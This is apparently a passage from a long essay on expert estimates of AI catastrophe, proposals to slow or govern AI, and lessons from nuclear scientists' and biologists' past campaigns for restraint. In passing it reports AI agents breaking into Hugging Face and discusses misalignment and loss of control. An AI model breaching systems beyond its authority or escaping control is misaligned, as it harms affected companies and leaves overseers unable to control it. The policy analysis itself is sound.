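| Saeri and colleagues, September–November 2025 | AI risk specialists; 20% of those whose invitations the team could track | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, by 2030 | Mean of 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks |

The Delphi result is easy to misread, because "catastrophic" in that study is a far weaker term than "extinction". One threshold was a million deaths, or about one person in 8,000 worldwide. The panel could also count a financial loss of over $100 billion, or damage to institutions on the scale of "global democratic collapse". Dividing $100 billion by a million deaths gives $100,000 per death, so a risk could count as catastrophic through financial losses that most people would find much less terrible than the deaths. Americans reported nearly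 $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025 alone, about a fifth of the financial threshold.

Saeri and colleagues had each expert divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and averaged the results. The highest average for catastrophic harm was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, followed by 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The averages for the 18 risk categories can't be added together, because one disaster could belong to several categories. An average of 10% also doesn't mean that most experts would say 10%. The experts disagreed most about the likelihood of catastrophic harm, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

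Small differences in wording can change a headline. Experts in LEAP predicted what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to actual AI progress. LEAP's first report presented their answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

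Experts agree to some extent on the odds. Most of the evidence suggests that a typical expert thinks a civilisation-scale disaster is unlikely, but far too likely to ignore. But even a range from 2% to 10% leaves a lot unsettled. In the invented two-developer game, raising the risk of one developer racing from 2% to 5% was enough to make mutual restraint possible. Some experts are also far more alarmed than the median. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei in 2016, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By contrast, the median expert on the 2026 panel put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1%, even with rapid progress.

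### Who counts as an expert, and who replies

The three surveys define an expert differently. Grace and colleagues chose people who publish AI research. They know how the systems work, but may know little about pandemics or how governments respond to emergencies. LEAP covers a wider range of professions. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The Delphi panel consisted of people who work on AI risk and had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications.

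This last choice probably raises the estimates. People who make a career of studying a risk tend to be those who take it seriously, and each expert rated only the risks in their own specialty, leaving 34 to 163 raters per risk. Some experts had nominated themselves through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems and cite research in which specialists gave much higher odds of extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. On the smaller AI disaster in the 2026 panel, however, the superforecasters were more pessimistic.

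Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. More than two years after the researchers' 2023 survey, people who chose to attend a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI answered a slightly different version of the same question before the event started. Their average estimate was 50.5%. The later date and the changed question may explain some of the difference from the researchers' estimates, but the main reason is probably that worried people go to such events.

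The 2023 survey's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers and heard back from 15%, so something similar could have inflated its results. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace argues that worried researchers did not produce the result. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", the team paid participants, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The most convincing evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

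That rules out the simplest version of the objection. Researchers who find the subject silly may still have stayed away, though Grace's small, informal poll suggested that only about a tenth of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions. Grace also discusses the worry that people unused to probabilities say 5% when they mean something tiny. She treats the numbers as rough guesses, but says they disprove the once common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

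### What should anyone do?

Researchers agreed in 2023 that there should be more safety research, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity. Field asked when we should build artificial general intelligence, defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options ran from "never" to "as fast as possible", and there was little consensus between or within professions. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon".

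The Delphi panel did agree on who should act. For most of the 24 risks, it gave the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts to imagine that organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", but did not specify any or ask which measures would work. Under that assumption, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell by 8 percentage points to 9% for misalignment, and by 10 points to 12% for dangerous capabilities. The experts thus had some confidence in policy, but each may have had a different policy in mind.

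Experts who share a worry about AI can still want very different responses to it. In September 2026, three Stanford professors discussed the breach at Hugging Face and the difficulty of slowing AI down. Their suggestions, reported in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, included independent testing, designing systems for safety first, public oversight and more money for research on how AI behaves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, arguing that all relevant companies and governments should coordinate globally to halt the AI race.

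In making that case, the proposal refers to a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat. Part of its evidence is that 38% of researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The other 62% put it below 10%. Many of them may still consider the threat significant, but nothing in the survey indicates that they would support a halt, and the fact that researchers were split over the speed of progress suggests that many would not.

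### The case against slowing down

The most developed dissent now comes from people who take AI's capabilities seriously, rather than from those who think it is overhyped. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations change slowly, which limits how fast AI can transform society, whatever the models can do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI is "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are.

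Medicine is one of their examples. AI may well find promising drugs much faster, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years, so doubling the number of candidates does not double the number of cures. People who want the cures should therefore work on making trials faster and better, and those who fear sudden upheaval should notice how many such obstacles stand in its way.

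Kapoor and colleagues think that the heads of AI companies and many of their fiercest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would easily overcome these obstacles. That assumption leads the critics to concentrate on slowing capabilities. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which limits what anyone can achieve by restraining or aligning a few of them. They would put more effort into resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand attacks and failures, which they call the most neglected defence.

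Kapoor and colleagues also question the forecasts of automated AI research behind *Pacing the Frontier*. They take the possibility of such automation seriously, but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Models are improving fast, and the group plans to repeat the test with newer ones.

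The argument from slow institutions is most persuasive for harms that come from ordinary adoption, such as job losses. It is less persuasive where a system can cause damage without anyone choosing to adopt it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could do so without that company reorganising its work. Kapoor and colleagues would presumably reply that companies need better defences, and such resilience would help. But institutions also need time to build it, and pacing is one way to provide that time. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal.

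Emily Bender, the linguist who criticised both statements of 2023, rejects the question. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "AI" has been a marketing label since 1956 and covers unrelated technologies, from protein models to chatbots. If so, "the risk from AI" has no clear meaning and a survey can't estimate it. This objection has some force against a question about "future AI advances" in general, but less against one about whether a language model could help someone build a weapon.

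### Standing assessments

In a scientific assessment, experts review the evidence together and write down what it supports, whereas open letters and surveys collect opinions that people already hold. For AI, the main example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain requested. The first edition came out in early 2025 and the second in February 2026.

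More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which states that they had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The British government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, had also signed both statements of 2023, so a sceptic might doubt his neutrality, though a hundred contributors with different views are some protection against bias.

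The authors do not restrict themselves to peer-reviewed work, because doing so would leave them far behind the technology. For the first edition, they judged sources by originality, impact and how openly each one discussed its methods, limitations and opposing views.

One point of agreement in the 2026 edition is that AI capabilities have continued to improve. The edition also recommends that developers layer several safeguards instead of relying on one, and highlights incident reporting and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. It does not make specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in its summary. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) cites the first edition as evidence that experts disagree most about extreme risks.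 The first edition also reported a high-level consensus that openly released models should be judged by the risk they add to what already exists, though experts still disagreed about how large that added risk is.

Bommasani, who also co-wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, thinks such a report should only summarise evidence, and that forming a consensus is a separate task. When he wrote, he knew of no established process for doing this in AI policy. He proposed using the NeurIPS conference because it attracts researchers from across the field, with more than 16,000 attending in person in 2024. It could start with a year-round working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after.

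His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate its authors, and a bureau of experts selects them. The authors seek agreement through debate instead of voting. Where they can't agree, they use standard phrases tied to numerical likelihoods or describe the competing interpretations. Governments then edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. This makes it hard for a government to dispute the summary later. No government has to approve the AI report in this way, so its authors are freer and can publish more often, but a government can ignore it more easily.

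Bommasani acknowledges a known weakness in the climate panel's method. Authors who need to agree tend to concentrate on expected outcomes, where the numbers are firmest, and may play down extreme ones. Applied to AI, the method could leave out the dangers that prompted the open letters.

Bommasani expects two other objections: that the conference should stay out of policy, and that AI researchers are too divided. He replies to the second that climate scientists disagreed fiercely too, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure things. He would begin with technical questions, such as which safety tests are valid and whether the amount of computation used in training is a good way to decide which models to regulate. Regulators need those answers, and researchers have a fair chance of agreeing on them. He deliberately leaves out whether AI should be regulated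 now. The AI industry also pays for much of the conference and employs many attendees, but Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this problem.

The United Nations has since created its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has issued a *Preliminary Report*. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 makes development depend on scientific consensus. A list of signatures could not establish that consensus, so the statement could not work as written without a body of this kind.

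## What did the warnings of nuclear scientists achieve?

Physicists tried to restrain a dangerous technology long before AI researchers did. Between 1939 and 1963 they tried to keep a discovery secret, argued against dropping the atomic bomb on Japan, lobbied over who should control atomic energy, advised against building a hydrogen bomb and campaigned to stop nuclear tests. They got at least part of what they wanted in three of these five cases, though it is harder to tell how much of that they caused.

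### Keeping fission secret, 1939–1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In January 1939 he learned that neutrons, particles found in the atomic nucleus, can split uranium atoms. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, a bomb might be possible. Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) pieced together what happened next from letters, cables and interviews.

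Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, at first replied "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely, and he believed in open publication. By mid-March, he and Szilard had found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he went along with most of his colleagues and asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers.

Szilard's friends then cabled Paris, where Frédéric Joliot's team was running similar experiments. Under the friends' plan, physicists would still send papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would share manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate despite his doubts.

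Joliot's team refused because they believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that every laboratory would stick to such an unusual pact, and feared losing funding for nuclear power research if others published first. Fermi had written to Joliot in February without mentioning secrecy, and a misleading press release suggested that Americans had already announced the key result. Joliot was in much the same position as a developer in an assurance game that thinks its rivals will probably race. Weart suspects that a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have been more convincing than a cable from two refugees.

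On 22 April 1939, *Nature* published the French team's estimate of the number of neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research into nuclear energy.

A year later, a similar plan worked in the United States. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee released the harmless papers and held back the rest, promising to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled the publication of all American fission research, without government involvement. Germany was defeating France by then, which made the danger much easier to believe in. Breit also needed only a few editors to agree, because they could stop a paper without its author's consent.

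Perhaps the most important secret was Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. A senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him not to publish it. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon would not work and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing the measurement might have changed the course of the war.

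Katja Grace, who later led the survey of AI researchers, reached a more cautious conclusion in a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. MIRI commissioned the study to look for lessons about AI and other disruptive technologies. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons. Secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that prominent names had disappeared from Western journals and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb.

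Grace also found that the best-known warning of the period had less effect than its reputation suggests. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, prepared with Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, but the letter does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

### Advice against dropping the bomb, 1945

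By 1945 Szilard was chief physicist at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the bomb. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on nuclear policy, recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later, seven Chicago scientists led by the physicist James Franck proposed an alternative.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb "on the desert or a barren island" before representatives of all the United Nations. It argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control nuclear weapons, and that without an agreement, other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the report.

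The scientists' forecast was accurate, but that did not help them. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says that Franck took the report to Washington himself, but an aide lied to him that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was away. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report.

The government also received different advice from four more senior physicists: Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Fermi. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they reported that scientists disagreed, but that they themselves saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in the political and military questions. On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with them. Officials who wanted to use the bomb could now point to eminent scientists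 who agreed.

Szilard then collected signatures for *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which asked Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed, public terms of surrender, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities first. The version of 17 July has 70 signatures, including Szilard's. Other counts differ partly because some people signed earlier drafts and some signed at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee.

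Truman did not see the petition before the bombing. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) explains that the petition had to go through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did not forward it to Stimson's office until August. The military stopped people from circulating it at Oak Ridge. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures.

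Signing the petition was also risky. Officials later drew up lists that labeled the signers "Important" or "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published a transcript of the petition, thinks officials probably used these lists to retaliate. Few of the signers worked on weapons after the war, though some avoided it for moral reasons.

The petition would probably have failed even if Truman had read it. His advisers had already recommended an attack, and so had the four senior physicists. On 26 July the Allies also published surrender terms, which Japan did not accept. That came fairly close to meeting Szilard's main condition, although the Allies did not mention the atomic bomb.

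### Civilian control, 1945–1946

After Hiroshima, the scientists could take their arguments to Congress and the press. Their first target was the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted. It would have given a new commission sweeping powers over nuclear research and allowed the armed forces a large role. In October 1945, Truman asked Congress to pass it quickly. Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found it acceptable, but many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected to the secrecy and the military influence.

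The scientists formed associations, visited members of Congress and testified at hearings. TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that a House committee, "flooded with scientists' protests", had started to overhaul the bill. Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement on 20 December. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The new law transferred the American nuclear programme from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilians.

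The evidence that scientists made a difference is better here than in most of these episodes. Scientists organised against a bill that the president supported, and Congress then dropped it. According to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress rejected the bill because it gave the military too much power, an argument that the scientists' movement in particular had pushed. But several legislators also opposed the bill, and the scientists were asking Congress to follow a long American tradition of civilian control over the armed forces.

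The scientists did not get everything they wanted. The final law kept tight controls on nuclear information and created a military committee to advise the civilian commission, which later built thousands of nuclear weapons. The scientists' larger aim was international control of nuclear energy, but governments failed to agree on it at the United Nations.

### Advice against the hydrogen bomb, 1949

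In the autumn of 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, the commission asked its scientific advisers whether to rush to develop a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, and all eight members at its October meeting advised against a crash programme.

Six of them thought the United States should never build such a weapon, because it could destroy civilian populations on an almost unlimited scale. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to pledge not to build one, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke its pledge.

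The commissioners also opposed the bomb, by three votes to two. But Teller, Lawrence, military leaders and members of Congress lobbied for it. They argued mainly that the Soviet Union might build it first. Truman announced in January 1950 that the work would continue. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb nine months later.

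Under Haas's theory of expert influence, the advisers should have been in a strong position because they had an official role and the government faced a difficult technical question after a shock. But the shock was a rival's bomb, which made restraint look more dangerous to decision-makers.

American restraint might not have slowed the Soviet Union. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen an American decision to stop as a trick or a sign of weakness. This is one man's judgement about a situation that never arose, but it illustrates why the offer of a pledge might have failed.

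In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges against him.

### The campaign against nuclear testing

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was far larger than expected, equal to 15 million tons of TNT. It covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive dust, or fallout, and one of them died. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, worked out that such bombs released much more radioactivity than American officials had admitted.

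Fallout from nuclear tests changed the politics of nuclear weapons, because it meant a bomb could harm people without being used in war. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) argues that scientists played a key part in this change by challenging official claims that fallout was nearly harmless.

Rotblat shared his findings with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who drafted a statement for eminent scientists to sign. Einstein signed it shortly before he died in April 1955, and Russell read it to a packed press conference in London on 9 July. The statement, now known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, had 11 signatories, nine of whom already held Nobel prizes. It warned that the survival of the human species was "in doubt", called for an end to war, and asked scientists to meet and discuss the danger.

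Governments did not renounce war, but 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, did meet in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, recalls that the organisers expected the meeting to end in disagreement. Instead, the participants agreed on most of the agenda and set up a permanent organisation.

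The organisers then asked American and British scientists what kind of meetings they wanted. Only a few chose large gatherings that would issue resolutions to the world. Most preferred smaller meetings, either to clarify scientists' own thinking or to influence governments. Participants came as individuals, not as government delegates, and the organisers usually kept the press out, so participants could test ideas without defending an official position. The Soviet Academy of Sciences sent some of its best scientists, who had influence with Soviet leaders.

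Linus Pauling, an American chemist who had signed the manifesto, took a more public approach. In 1957 he launched a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, reports that 2,000 American scientists had signed after two weeks and 11,000 scientists around the world within a few months. Pauling delivered just over 9,000 names to the United Nations in January 1958, and the 11,000 total includes names added later. Gronlund mistakenly lists Einstein, who had died two years before the petition, among the first signers.

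The petition came from scientists, but fallout also worried people who knew little about nuclear strategy. Strontium-90, a radioactive ingredient of fallout, behaves like calcium and builds up in bones and teeth. In 1958 researchers in St. Louis, Missouri, started collecting children's baby teeth to measure it. *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* (Knox, 2025) reports that they had gathered about 300,000 teeth by 1970, with help from dentists, schools and libraries. Strontium-90 levels rose sharply during periods of heavy testing, although the nearest test site was more than a thousand miles away.

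Knox, who works for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, writes that this kind of evidence ultimately convinced leaders to ban atmospheric tests. The survey can't account for all of that, because its first results appeared in 1961 and researchers collected many of the teeth after the treaty. But by then they had started to measure the harm, and parents who posted a tooth to the laboratory had taken part in the campaign.

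Soviet citizens could not campaign as freely, but some insiders shared the concern. Sakharov and Pauling separately estimated that radioactive carbon from the tests would eventually cause millions of cancers and genetic defects. Sakharov asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for fewer large tests, but Khrushchev ignored him.

### A moratorium, and then a treaty

In March 1958 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing. Dwight Eisenhower offered to join the moratorium that August, and by early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped. Their diplomats began negotiating a permanent ban but could not agree on how to check for secret underground tests.

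France tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested, equal to about 50 million tons of TNT. The world's nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year. The public was still concerned about fallout, but no treaty required any of these countries to refrain from testing.

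The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests as long as they do not spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. A country can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty does not provide for inspections.

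In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) explain why the ban was only partial. American opponents of a full ban claimed that the Soviet Union could hide an underground explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern, which would make its seismic signal 300 times weaker. The United States therefore demanded many inspections every year, which Soviet leaders feared would be used for spying.

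The three signatories never tested in the atmosphere again. France and China did not sign. France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980. Worldwide fallout peaked in 1963 and then fell sharply, so the treaty solved much of the problem that had alarmed the public.

Testing continued after the treaty. The United States carried out 1,030 tests between 1945 and 1992, about two-thirds of them after the treaty, and went on developing new weapons. *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025) therefore calls it an environmental treaty, not an arms-control treaty. Rotblat remembered it more favourably, as one of several agreements that slowed the arms race.

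### Did scientists and protesters cause the test ban?

Several historians give them a large share of the credit. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against nuclear weapons, argues that public protest pushed governments into restraint they would not otherwise have chosen. Jeffrey Knopf argues in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest also made American presidents more willing to negotiate. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces how ideas from international meetings of scientists reached the Soviet government. Kraft and colleagues consider it the most important work on Pugwash, though the successes they highlight from it are two later treaties, on missile defences (1972) and medium-range missiles (1987).

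Jerome Wiesner, John F. Kennedy's science adviser, later gave Pauling and two protest groups, not arms-control officials, the main credit for moving the president towards the treaty. Wiesner knew Kennedy's thinking well, but he supported arms control himself and was relying on memory.

The influence of the Pugwash meetings is harder to trace because participants met privately and many of the relevant government records are still secret. Kraft and colleagues think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. Several of the people who make stronger claims took part in these efforts or in later ones like them, which gives them inside knowledge but also a motive to believe that their work mattered.

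One rival explanation for the treaty is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. Their governments signed the treaty less than a year later. The crisis may well explain why Kennedy and Khrushchev became more willing to compromise, but not why they compromised on testing in particular. Diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, when the campaign against fallout had already been growing for four years.

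Another explanation is that atmospheric tests were easy to detect. Aircraft could collect radioactive debris outside the country that had carried out a test, so neither side needed inspectors. This explains why the treaty covers atmospheric tests but not underground ones. But it can't explain the date, because atmospheric tests had been just as easy to detect in 1959, when Eisenhower proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere. Khrushchev turned down that proposal and a similar one from Kennedy and the British prime minister in 1961.

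The signatories also gave up little by agreeing to the treaty. By 1963 they knew how to test underground, so they could keep improving their weapons while ending the practice that had caused most of the protest. France and China had more to lose because they were still building their first arsenals. They had the same scientific evidence about fallout and faced the same protests abroad, but continued testing in the atmosphere for years.

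These explanations are largely compatible. Scientists and protesters made fallout a political problem, which created a reason to ban the tests that caused it. The missile crisis probably made Kennedy and Khrushchev readier to settle, and the option of testing underground made a settlement acceptable. They might still have reached some agreement after the crisis without the campaign, but it is hard to see why they would have started with fallout. The campaign would probably have failed without the underground option, as the campaign for a complete ban did.

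### Measuring explosions in Kazakhstan

The dispute over detecting underground tests lasted another generation. In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet testing and invited the United States to do the same. Ronald Reagan's government was not interested. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, wanted to show that outsiders could check whether the Soviet Union had stopped.

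At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, the American physicist Thomas Cochran proposed that American and Soviet scientists set up seismic stations around each other's test sites. Velikhov got permission from his government over a weekend and signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, the American environmental group where Cochran worked. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July. Their instruments recorded higher-frequency vibrations, which help to distinguish a small nuclear explosion from an earthquake, and the seismologists used chemical explosions to measure how the local rock carried the signals.

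The House of Representatives responded quickly, voting in August 1986 to halt American tests above 1,000 tons of TNT for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. But the Senate did not agree to stop testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The law passed that year also required the government to negotiate a complete ban, and countries began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996.

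Cochran and two other participants, Frank von Hippel and Roald Sagdeev, say that the openness of the Soviet project had a "dramatic impact" on the House. The House voted within weeks of the seismologists' arrival, which supports their claim. The end of the Cold War better explains the Senate's decision six years later.

Scientists had a clearer effect on an older agreement. In 1974 the two countries had signed a treaty limiting underground tests to the equivalent of 150,000 tons of TNT, but they could not agree on how to measure the explosions. The Soviet Union wanted to use distant seismic stations, while the United States insisted on a cable buried near the bomb. Gronlund reports that the same group of scientists suggested trying both methods on a test in each country. The governments did so in 1988, found that seismic measurements worked, and ratified the treaty in 1990. Gronlund credits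 these few scientists with the ratification. Both governments had become friendlier by then, but the scientists had removed the objection that had held up the treaty for years.

The complete ban still has no legal force because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Even so, von Hippel and colleagues write that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied since 1998. Here the kind of development norm that AI campaigners want seems to have taken hold without a binding rule, though only after governments had spent decades improving their weapons.

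### What the successes had in common

In *Once More Into the Breach*, Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021) point out that physicists' secret wartime efforts to influence American nuclear policy all failed, and that scientists began to succeed in Congress once the public was listening. The five episodes largely fit that pattern, but they differ in how much the government would have had to give up to grant each request.

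| Episode | Did the public know? | Did leading scientists agree? | What would the government give up? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939–1940 | Hardly | Not in 1939; mostly by mid-1940 | Nothing | Failed internationally, then worked in the United States |
| Use of the bomb, 1945 | No | No | A weapon ready for use in a war | Failed |
| Civilian control, 1945–1946 | Yes | No | Some military authority | Mostly succeeded |
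| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Very little | The official advisers did; others objected | A weapon that its rival might build | Failed |
| Test ban, 1954–1963 | Yes | No | Atmospheric tests, but not underground ones | Partly succeeded |

Agreement among scientists seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The official advisers were united in 1949, but the government rejected their advice. In the two public successes, prominent scientists were on both sides. Five well-known episodes are too few to establish a rule, but they give little support to the idea that governments do what their experts want once enough of them agree.

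Public attention helped most when people thought a policy threatened them personally. In the late 1960s the American army planned to put nuclear-armed missile interceptors near major cities. Physicists had already argued that an enemy could easily defeat such a system, but Congress paid more attention when suburban residents objected to having nuclear weapons nearby. Scientists from a laboratory near Chicago gave the residents facts and arguments to use against defence officials. The government cancelled the system in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on missile defences.

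But attention was not enough when protesters asked the government for a major concession. About a million people gathered in New York in June 1982 to call for a freeze in the nuclear arms race, and Reagan did not agree to one. By May 1986, 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had pledged not to take money from his programme for missile defences in space. Giving up possible research funding is a stronger commitment than signing a warning, and their protest got a lot of press coverage. The government could still pay other researchers, and the programme continued until 1993.

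The effort to keep fission research secret in 1940 succeeded without public attention because physicists and journal editors controlled the papers they wanted to withhold. Szilard had no such control over the bomb, which belonged to the army, and could only ask Truman to hold it back. Biologists in the 1970s also controlled the experiments they thought might be dangerous, and they paused them before meeting at Asilomar in California in 1975.

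Where success depended on a rival, scientists also had to deal with doubts about what the rival would do. Joliot did not trust other laboratories to stay silent, and Truman's advisers did not trust Stalin to give up the hydrogen bomb. More signatures would not have reassured either of them. The seismologists who went to Kazakhstan were more useful because their instruments could show whether the other side was keeping its word.

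## What happened when biologists paused or limited their own research?

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Some of them feared this could create new diseases, and in 1974 they asked colleagues around the world to stop the experiments that seemed most dangerous. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. Most of the work resumed seven months later, under safety rules the scientists had largely written themselves.

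In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His group also considered putting the virus's DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When his student Janet Mertz described the work at a summer course, Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, called Berg to object that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes from person to person.

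*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) uses archives, tape recordings and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Berg asked other scientists for their opinions, and that autumn he postponed the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*. In January 1973 he held a small conference on the hazards of tumour viruses at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The participants found no proof that any known virus caused cancer in humans. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, apparently without any change in cancer rates. The danger was therefore hypothetical from the start, but Berg still thought it called for caution.

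### The call for a moratorium

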